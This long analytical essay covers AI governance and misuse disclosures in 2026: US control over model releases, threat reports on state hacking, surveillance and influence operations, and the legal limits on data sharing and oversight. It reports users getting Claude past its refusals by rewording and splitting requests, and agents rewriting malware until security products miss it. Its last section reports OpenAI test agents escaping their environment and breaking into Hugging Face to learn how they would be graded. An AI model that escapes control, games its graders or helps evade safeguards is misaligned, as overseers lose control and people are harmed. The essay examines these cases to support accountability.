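The administration had been divided over this for weeks. Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, described a struggle in May over whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should assess new models. Commerce's testing centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down because of White House "sensitivity". Uren wanted the intelligence agencies involved but not in charge, because models also raise questions about biology and the wider economy that those agencies are not equipped to judge.

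In early June an executive order proposed a compromise under which companies could volunteer to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing system. Just Security argued that it could not lawfully have done so without statutory authority, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. The government instead used export controls as the basis for its letter to Anthropic, and Anthropic complied.

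*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied without a letter, and according to PYMNTS, the administration approved the partners. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under President Biden, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". Khan might be expected to criticise this administration, but the government had not published any rules for either company to read beforehand.

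The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for AI model releases in early August and has kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center considers the framework "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

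AISI's tests partly answer Conner's last question. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, from 10 to 13 November, so at least one foreign government still gets early access to some models. It is not known whether Washington had to approve that access.

The effect can fairly be called "licensing", because a company that saw Anthropic lose two products overnight will hesitate to opt out of a voluntary arrangement. But an ordinary licensing system also has published conditions, a formal decision and usually an appeal. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. Bills now before Congress would create such a process.

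### Sovereign firms or borrowed power

Some of these events suggest that AI companies are acquiring the powers of states. In April Anthropic decided which organisations would get early protection against a new kind of attack. Its ownership rule worked like a trade sanction, and the company told the American military which uses of Claude were not allowed. Just Security concluded that a government that refuses to regulate AI companies still needs them and "remains at their mercy".

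The events of June suggest that the companies hold only delegated power, which a government can withdraw within days. Every customer lost access to two products after one letter, and OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after a request. The appeals court then let the Pentagon treat a supplier's control over its own product as a reason to exclude that supplier. The Cairo Review calls the trend "soft nationalization", in which companies stay private but operate increasingly like regulated strategic infrastructure.

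Project Glasswing supports both views. Anthropic exercised remarkable power by choosing who got Mythos, but The Cairo Review argues that a company concedes the main premise of the argument for state control when it declares its model too dangerous for general release. Officials who agreed that Mythos was dangerous had little reason to let Anthropic decide who could use it.

Anthropic got its power over Mythos by building the model, not from any government, so "delegated" is not quite the right word. The Commerce Department could stop people from using Mythos but had no substitute to offer them, and federal agencies were among the first users to get it back. The California ruling also shows that the government's power over the company has legal limits. Even so, the record since June mostly supports the view that an American company keeps this power only as long as Washington allows it.

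Other governments have no such power. Britain's institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but British customers still lost the model along with everyone else when the order came. A hospital in Manchester can't remove Anthropic's directors or the US commerce secretary, so it would gain little say if control passed from the directors to the secretary.

The order also did not make Anthropic accountable in Grant and Keohane's sense. The company suffered a severe penalty, but the government published neither the standard it had applied nor the evidence.

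The order didn't restrict Anthropic's investigations either. The company kept its logs and could still accuse anyone. But security firms were useful accusers because they were free from diplomacy, and an AI company that needs official goodwill for its next release has less of that freedom. Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could also complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares. If its investigators caught an American agency misusing Claude, publishing the case could now put the company at risk of another shutdown or trouble with its next release.

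The 19 days without Fable may make foreign customers more interested in open models. The Cairo Review expects each extension of Washington's control to make these models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI could not see what a state hacker did with a privately run copy.

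## June to October 2026: what the largest disclosures show

The misuse that AI companies disclosed in 2026 mostly involved weaker models than the ones Anthropic and the US government fought over. Between June and October, Anthropic published a statistical study of banned hackers and a report with about 40 cases, and OpenAI exposed three elaborate propaganda operations. Earlier disclosures covered too few cases to show whether some countries misuse AI more than others or just get caught and named more often, but the new ones allow at least a rough test.

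### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

In June, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample was not random, because the researchers kept only the banned accounts with enough detail to match the user's actions to MITRE's catalogue of hacking techniques. They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

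| Part of the score | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent was, how skilled the user seemed, links to known groups, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help with the harm, and whether the user worked through a tool that can automate actions |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

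Claude itself graded the users' skill from their prompts.

Most users were preparing for attacks. Two-thirds wanted help with malware, and 84 per cent used Claude to avoid detection in some way. Only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, used it for lateral movement, spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those 54 averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group, partly because the score gives points for harmful activity. GTG-1002 scored the full 100 points. Dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many techniques as its 30, but GTG-1002 had Claude link them together with little supervision.

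The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also concluded that more people are using AI for hacking, but they published only percentages, not the number of accounts, so readers cannot check this.

Banned accounts can't show how common misuse is, because a company can only ban the users it notices. Suppose 1,000 users ask a model for malware, and another 1,000 have it move through networks they have broken into, one innocent-looking command at a time. The company catches and bans 60 per cent of the malware writers and 5 per cent of the intruders. Intruders are then fewer than 8 per cent of the 650 banned users, although they are half of all the misusers. If the company doubles its catch rate for intruders, their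 share of the bans rises to 14 per cent, even though the users' behaviour hasn't changed.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much this distorts the figures. Choosing accounts with detailed records probably distorts them further, since investigators presumably write most about the users who worry them.

The study also doesn't separate state operators from criminals. Its median user tried 16 techniques, a range that might have suggested a well-funded group five years earlier. Anthropic wrote in September that skill was no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. Investigators who once treated a skilled attack as a clue to state backing now have to rely more on targets, infrastructure and documents.

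### Russian hackers on hotel Wi-Fi

Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable or new, and cautioned that they were not typical. The most detailed espionage case concerns GTG-20006, the suspected Russian group, which mainly attacked Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, and companies that make military drones or their parts.

Claude helped at every stage. Automated workflows looked up targets, registered web domains and sent phishing emails. The group mainly broke in through device code phishing, which exploits a legitimate way to sign in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as televisions. The device displays a short code, and its owner enters the code on a website to connect it. The hackers requested a code and persuaded the victim to enter it, so the victim unknowingly logged them in. The hackers took email records from at least eight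 organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.

The group compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach travellers. It changed the records that translate website names into numerical addresses, which sent guests' traffic to its own servers. Those servers offered malware for Windows, Android and Apple devices. The hackers could identify Ukrainian officials and drone makers by comparing stolen hotel records with data from guests' devices.

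AI agents also checked whether security products recognised the malware and, if one did, rewrote and rebuilt it until none did. Defenders have long benefited from the fact that each new detection forces hackers to rework their malware. If agents can do that work quickly and cheaply, detection will slow hackers down much less.

The group stole a drone company's complete software kit for a vision system and spent several days working out how the system functioned. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. People still chose each target and intervened to refine the instructions for the automated work.

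In July, Microsoft (2026) had already described the hotel attacks from the victims' side. It reported widespread compromises of hotel Wi-Fi in several countries and attributed them to a branch of Midnight Blizzard, based on the hackers' techniques and choice of victims. Some details closely match Anthropic's. Anthropic listed malware called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft found malware that installed itself as "Cloud Sync Service" and received commands from a "CloudSync Console". Both companies described programs that stopped the victim's security software from updating. The most likely explanation is that they were watching the same group.

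Outsiders never got a second account like this for GTG-1002. But Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, so the two accounts in this case are not fully independent.

Russia's involvement in the attacks is more certain than which of its agencies was responsible. Midnight Blizzard is associated with the Foreign Intelligence Service, but CPO Magazine reported that the security firm ReliaQuest had linked a similar hotel campaign to APT28, the military intelligence (GRU) group. Microsoft acknowledged that the hotel attacks resembled a GRU operation it had exposed in April, but concluded that a different group had carried them out. Anthropic's cautious wording about the link to Midnight Blizzard was about as strong as the evidence supported.

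### Chinese police and state security

GTG-14021 is Anthropic's name for three linked operations by people connected to local police and state security in China. They used Claude for "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code to collect social media posts, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. One of the accounts the unit tracked belonged to the dissident Li Ying. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), Chinese users of ChatGPT also targeted him, but the models refused to write personal attacks.

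A user at a police academy asked Claude for a weekly stability report. Claude refused, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This meant stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews, or closely watching their movements and messages. Anthropic calls this user a student in one passage and an academic in another. If the user was a student, the request may have been a class exercise, which would be much weaker evidence of state repression than a report written for the police.

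A local state security bureau used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, then turned its method into a manual for colleagues. It also asked Claude for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic considered such scouting the most serious part of the case, since it could precede an operation against the people there.

The evidence of a state link is stronger here than in most published cases. Over many sessions, an outsider would struggle to fake the combination of access to a government database, reports in official templates and a manual written for a bureau's staff.

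Anthropic admitted that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Claude eventually complied with the police academy user after further prompting, and in another operation nothing stopped it from complying over many sessions. Anthropic did not disclose how many reports Claude wrote or how long the users worked before the company noticed them. It also did not mention warning the ten citizens or the organisers of the march. A warning might have put people in China in more danger, but that reason hardly applies to the organisers in Vancouver.

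Other cases suggest that the safeguards failed when a request's harmful purpose was less obvious. Claude often helped two units linked to Iran's security forces with surveillance software, but refused their explicit requests to profile people. One of their tools, a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, collected people's identities. Claude refused nine of ten plainly malicious requests from another Iranian user, but the safeguards did worse when that user split the work into small pieces that each looked like ordinary web development.

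The report also covers recruitment and weapons. A Chinese user who knew no Arabic had Claude write messages in Syrian Arabic to people who might have access to Uyghur fighters in Syria, and offered them money for information. In northern Yemen, a group used several instances of Claude as a team to develop software for guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

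In some cases the evidence of a state link is weak. Anthropic described GTG-10007, a group of Chinese hackers, as running a "sustained espionage operation". Two members were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Some of the group's material matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic identified no government client, and the group's hands-on break-ins focused on victims inside China.

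### False institutions

The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August used the names of real scholars to appear credible. The International Burke Institute claimed to be in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

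Reporters then contacted some of the people on the list. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported that Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, denied any connection with the institute, and that another listed author learned of the website only when Fortune called. Two of the supposed experts had died before the institute existed. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reported that at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied being a partner.

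The institute insisted that it was a legitimate think tank. After OpenAI published its report, the institute's website credited the migration article to one of the real authors, which suggests that someone there had read the criticism.

OpenAI's models had written the promotional posts but not the articles. One article called a German government the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. This suggests that the writer spoke a Slavic language, but not necessarily that they were in Russia. Meta provided better evidence. After reviewing information from OpenAI, it removed related activity on Facebook and Instagram and reported that the operators had tried to place invented papers by invented authors on academic websites.

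Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, used this case to argue that AI companies should publish threat reports regularly, as social networks learned to do. The case supports that argument well, because OpenAI's investigation of a few social media posts led the company to an institution that reporters, scholars and Meta could examine for themselves.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two more campaigns. The Russians behind Dark Clark appeared to control the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk, it employed local researchers who apparently did genuine work without knowing that Russians were in charge. The operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

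Bot Mutiny reported that they also claimed to have impersonated officials, using a fake email address in the name of a regional education directorate. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) described how they tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

A month earlier, Anthropic had tied a Claude user in the Central African Republic to Politology, the Russian organisation possibly linked to Dark Clark. The user produced pro-Russian material for a radio station, forged government documents and had Claude help decide which of the station's staff to dismiss. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner Group, gave Anthropic a tip and independently identified the people involved.

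Iran's campaign, Bogus Bylines, relied on seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of their articles in about a dozen publications, mostly small or medium-sized and focused on world affairs. One publication had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI did not name the publications, which spared them embarrassment but left their readers unable to tell which articles the operators had planted.

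### Checking the Breakout Scale ratings

OpenAI and Anthropic both used the Breakout Scale to rate how far these operations spread. The table compares their ratings with the scale's definition.

| Operation | Company's rating | Published evidence of spread | Does the rating fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | 5 | False claims in news outlets; fact-checks and official denials | At least 4; 5 needs a prominent person who spread the claims |
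| Central African radio (Russia) | 4 | Daily broadcasts; local news outlets carried the material | Yes |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | Lower 3 | Several platforms; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Yes, if enough of the followers are genuine |
| Three propaganda institutions (Iran) | 3 | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | Looks like 2 |
| Fake news for rural voters (Bangladesh) | 3 | No sign of an audience beyond the channels that carried it | Looks like 2 |
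| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood (United Arab Emirates) | 3 | About 300 fake influencer accounts across several platforms | Looks like 2 |
| Network of 70 fake news sites (France) | 2 | Its own websites and accounts | Yes |
| Election platform for Malaysia (Turkey) | 2 | About 1,000 fake accounts, a news site and a video channel | Yes |
| Iranian opposition in exile | 2 | Its own broadcasters and social media accounts | Yes |
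| Political posts in Kenya | 1 | Fake accounts on one platform | Yes |
| Russian state media | None | Posts by Sputnik; text broadcast on Russian television | At least 4 if a state's own broadcasts count |

Anthropic seems to have rated three operations Category 3 because they appeared on several platforms. Category 3 also requires an operation to reach several communities, and Anthropic did not show that these three had. It wrote that a higher rating for the Emirati campaign would need broad public attention or an effect on policy, but coverage in mainstream news is enough for Category 4.

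Anthropic also contradicts itself about that campaign. The user wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. In its summary of trends, Anthropic writes that such testimony was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it writes that it could not confirm whether any testimony reached its intended audience. If witnesses did read out words written on behalf of a government involved in Sudan's war, the campaign mattered far more than its fake accounts suggest.

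Antoniuk mentions official denials of Dark Clark's false claims but no politician or celebrity who repeated them. A denial draws attention to a story, but it doesn't qualify as amplification on the scale.

These errors mostly fall into one category, and not all of them exaggerate the threat, since Anthropic left the Russian state media case unrated. But they make it unsafe to compare ratings between companies, and they mean that a rise in the average rating doesn't prove operations have become more effective.

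### Whom the companies have named

Anthropic's September report covered more than America's rivals. It linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood with "high confidence" to officials of the United Arab Emirates, a close American partner. Anthropic also banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The user was building a system to locate social media users in Iran and the Gulf and sort them by political views. The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a very similar S2T product in 2023, using a leaked brochure, which makes the link to S2T more convincing.

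In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At the consultant's request, it could produce a dossier on any phone number without a warrant. The system runs on local computers with its own AI model, so banning the consultant did not switch it off.

The table lists the main states and commercial vendors that AI companies have named since 2024. It leaves out companies accused only of distillation.

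| Country | Body or firm | Who named it, and when | Claimed link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unnamed city police unit and state security bureau; earlier, "state-affiliated" hackers | Anthropic, 2026; Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024 | Direct for the police unit and the bureau |
| Russia | GRU Unit 26165; RT and Sputnik; Politology | Microsoft, 2024; Anthropic, 2026 | Direct for the GRU unit and state media |
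| Iran | Islamic Culture and Communications Organization and two other propaganda institutions; earlier, hackers connected to the Revolutionary Guard | Anthropic, 2026; Microsoft, 2024 | Direct for the institutions |
| North Korea | Emerald Sleet, a hacking group | Microsoft and OpenAI, 2024 | "State-affiliated" |
| United Arab Emirates | Unnamed government officials | Anthropic, 2026 | High confidence |
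| Mali | State intelligence service, through a consultant | Anthropic, 2026 | The service was the customer |
| Israel | STOIC | OpenAI, 2024 | None; the press later reported that a ministry had paid |
| Israel and Singapore | S2T | Anthropic, 2026 | Customers probably in the Gulf |
| France | LKM Company, an advertising agency | Anthropic, 2026 | None found |
| Turkey | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company | Anthropic, 2026 | No client named; it sought a contract with a Malaysian regulator |
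| Rwanda | None | OpenAI, 2024 | None |
| United States | None | OpenAI, 2024 | None |

The companies have linked misuse of their models to government bodies in six countries, four of which are rivals of the United States. The table lists no government body from a NATO country, though it lists firms from two.

### Why the same countries keep appearing

China, Russia and Iran may misuse AI more than other states. Prosecutors and security firms had documented many of their operations before chatbots existed, so their place at the top of the list is unsurprising. But the evidence in the September report is mixed. If these states far outdid all others in every kind of misuse, they should have dominated both its surveillance cases and its influence cases. Eight of the ten surveillance cases came from China or Iran, but only three of the nine influence cases came from Russia or Iran, and none came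 from China.

Rules on access explain part of the pattern. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so anyone who uses it there is breaking the rules. These users have to disguise their location, which gives investigators another way to notice them. Two scientists in excluded countries used Claude for work on toxins, and Anthropic banned them because of their location. Its safeguards had let most of the toxin work through by design, so a scientist in Boston could have made similar requests without appearing in a threat report.

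Threat reports also omit permitted use, such as the National Security Agency's reported work with Mythos. This may be why so many of the surveillance cases involve excluded countries. A friendly government can negotiate access, whereas a firm that runs fake news sites breaks the rules in any country.

Investigators also choose whose activity to examine. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 30 days of biological research linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It described no such review of American or allied institutions. In June, OpenAI defined part of its mission as stopping misuse by "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", but in its August report it described covert influence operations in terms that would apply to any government.

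Outside tips can reinforce these priorities or correct them. Leads from All Eyes on Wagner naturally concern Russia, but Anthropic found the Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI also reported comment spam apparently from the Philippines and a scam probably from Cambodia, so its investigators also find misuse in places that have little to do with America's rivalries.

Whether companies keep quiet about some governments is the hardest question to test, because outsiders cannot see unpublished cases. Anthropic withheld the countries in all five of its biology cases, but reasonably, since it did not accuse the scientists of intending harm. It did name the Emirates and S2T, which shows that it does not protect every partner of the United States. Neither example shows what it would do if it caught an American agency misusing its models.

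Access and the choice of where to look probably account for much of the imbalance, in addition to a real difference in how much these states do. To measure each effect, researchers would need to know how many accounts the companies examined from each country and how many cases they left out. Neither company publishes those numbers.

Journalists, not Microsoft's investigators, uncovered the best-known case involving an American ally. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft began another review, found support for parts of the story, and in September cut the unit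 off from some storage and AI services.

Unit 8200 was a paying Microsoft customer and did not need a VPN to get access. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not looked at the customer's data and that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain. Microsoft still referred only to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, although the newspapers had named Unit 8200.

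AI companies have a similar blind spot when they promise not to keep a customer's data. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for virologists in excluded countries sent requests through a service with such an agreement, and the agreement hid the content of those requests. Anthropic got its first lead only because a classifier blocked a request about making the chikungunya virus more dangerous. A government customer with the same agreement could hide more easily, since nothing about its location or identity would look suspicious.

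## Late 2026: legal limits and proposals for outside oversight

An outsider would have to see the cases AI companies never publish to find out whether they go easy on certain governments, and few people can demand access to those cases. American law regulates in some detail how a company gives its users' data to the authorities, but it places few restrictions on a company that accuses a foreign state.

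### Handing over user data

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, American investigators need at least a subpoena to get basic account details, such as a name, connection times and a payment method. They need a court order for most other records and, in practice, a search warrant for the contents of messages. When the target is a foreigner abroad, agencies can also use foreign intelligence law, which doesn't require evidence of a crime.

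The Act also generally bars a provider that serves the public from volunteering its customers' messages or account records to the government. The exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and the protection of the provider's own rights or property. A provider may also pass on messages about a crime if it came across them inadvertently, but this doesn't cover messages it finds by looking for state hackers.

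AI companies can share account records more easily with other companies than with the government. The Act lets providers disclose these records, though not message contents, to private parties. In the invented Velmark case, the AI company could therefore give Meta the phone number behind the four accounts, but it could volunteer that number to the FBI only under one of the Act's exceptions.

Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, and it fits chatbots poorly. A prompt goes to the company itself, so a court could treat the company as the message's recipient, and a recipient is free to disclose it. A court could also decide that users consented to disclosure when they accepted the terms of service. AI companies therefore probably have more freedom to disclose chats voluntarily than email providers have to disclose emails.

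European law is stricter about sending data abroad, but sometimes requires disclosure. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company can transfer personal data in response to a foreign court order only if a treaty backs the order or the transfer has another ground that the regulation recognises. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that host users' content to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If the DSA covers chats with AI models, a company that found plans to attack dissidents in Berlin would have to report the plans, whereas in the United States reporting would usually be voluntary.

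### When a company's search counts as the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, so a company that reads chats to enforce its own rules does not violate it. The police may generally repeat a private search without a warrant, as long as they don't go much further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court allowed federal agents to look again and test the powder.

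A company's search counts as a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts consider whether officials encouraged the search or took part in it, and many also ask whether the company had its own reasons to search. Courts have usually treated companies' scanning for child abuse images as private, because companies want such images off their services and federal law requires them to report any they find but not to look for them.

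If an AI company's filter wrongly flags an American security consultant and the company reads the consultant's chats on its own initiative, the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply. If an FBI agent asks the company to leave the account open and read everything for a month, the amendment probably does apply, and the agent would need a warrant. Whether it applies is much less clear if agencies regularly tell companies which kinds of users to look for and the companies then decide for themselves whom to investigate.

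Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that only software has examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's images to known child abuse images, but no Google employee had opened the user's files. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled that a police officer needed a warrant to open them. The Sixth Circuit had ruled the other way in a similar case a year earlier. A probe's score is far less certain than a match between two identical files, so an agent would have a weak case for reading flagged chats without a warrant if no employee had read them. Human review therefore also affects how much the police may see without a warrant.

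The Fourth Amendment doesn't protect most state-linked users, because under *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) it generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad who lack substantial ties to the United States.

### A law for hackers' traces

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that when companies share traces of hacking, the Act shields them from liability, antitrust claims and having to disclose the shared information. In return, they must remove personal information. The Act does not specifically address AI.

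The Act also leaves out much of what AI companies find. It covers threats to computer systems and excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, so a company that reports fake comments about an exiled editor can't rely on it. Distillation is a borderline case. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat data. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but that Congress should add distillation attacks (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

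The Act's original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short renewals, sometimes letting it lapse in between. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in early November that it would expire again on 11 December. The House had included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not. Daniel has seen little change in how existing partners share information, though he thinks uncertainty about the Act's future may have discouraged newcomers.

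Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Sharing the addresses of hackers' servers rarely raises a problem, as American antitrust agencies said in 2014. The 2015 Act exempts such exchanges, but it doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and a shared blacklist of users could look like both. Distillation raises a further difficulty for AI companies because the suspects are competitors who sell cheaper models. An agreement among the leading American companies to cut off those competitors could be a sensible security measure and still reduce competition.

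### Wrongful bans and false accusations

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans and the number of appeals it receives, most recently in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | – | – |
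| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. If the users who did not appeal had been wronged as often as those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal and nobody is likely to defend a fake account made in bulk. But some innocent users will not have appealed.

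These figures cover every kind of ban, including those for opening an account in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Anthropic does not publish how many bans involved suspected state links. Its study of hackers covered only 832 accounts, so even a very high error rate among suspected state operators would barely change the totals.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says banned users can appeal by logging in and filling out a form, which the company's own safeguards team reviews. Banned users can still export their data. An American user who loses the appeal can sue, but courts have usually dismissed such cases. The contract lets the company close accounts, and Section 230, a 1996 law, protects many decisions to remove users or their posts.

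Europeans have more formal rights. Where the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies, a company must give reasons for suspending an account, and users of online platforms can take disputes to a certified outside body. Anthropic accepts that some features of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers both account bans and the blocking of illegal web addresses. It is less clear that ordinary private chats fall under the same rules.

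Someone named in a threat report has to use defamation law to contest the accusation. If the AI company in the Velmark case had accused the wrong marketing firm, the firm could sue in the United States, where it would normally have to prove that the accusation was false and that the company was at fault. If the court considered the firm a public figure, the firm would have to show that the company knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted that it was true.

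A lawsuit is one of the few ways for an accused party to see a company's logs. But in California, a company can ask a judge to dismiss a weak suit over speech on a public issue before the company has to hand over evidence. The marketing firm might therefore have to show it had a strong case without seeing the records that would prove it. It would also have to answer questions about its own clients, which a contractor for a foreign ministry may not want to do.

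People usually can't sue over a report that doesn't name anyone. OpenAI didn't name the user who had targeted Sanae Takaichi, which protected someone who might be innocent but also made OpenAI less likely to be sued by the person with the best reason to challenge its evidence.

### OpenAI under investigation

OpenAI's own conduct has received far more outside scrutiny than any of its accusations. In July 2026, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

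OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes from the inquiry's scope. It could redact any non-public information except the inquiry's general scope and terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

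The three researchers first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, to clear up questions and fill gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, far more material than any outsider has seen from the chats behind a threat report. Because there was so much, they relied on AI agents to analyse much of it, and they acknowledged that those agents were often unreliable.

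Wijk and colleagues' access to the records changed the public account of the incident. Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders wanted the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would grade them. An outsider who sees the records can therefore correct even an honest account by someone close to the events. No outsider has had similar access to check whether Anthropic interpreted GTG-1002's logs correctly.

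But METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the copy of the report on LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that Congress require it after serious incidents.

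METR had already asked companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and letting independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* records that the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but a client can choose what it asks a hired firm to check.

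California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance.

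According to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The comparison shows that legal authority can bring out more information, because no reader of OpenAI's published reports could have worked out the larger number. Readers of threat reports likewise can't work out how many cases go unpublished.

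California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoena with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI disputes this. In a reply quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also complained that California had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab shares. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

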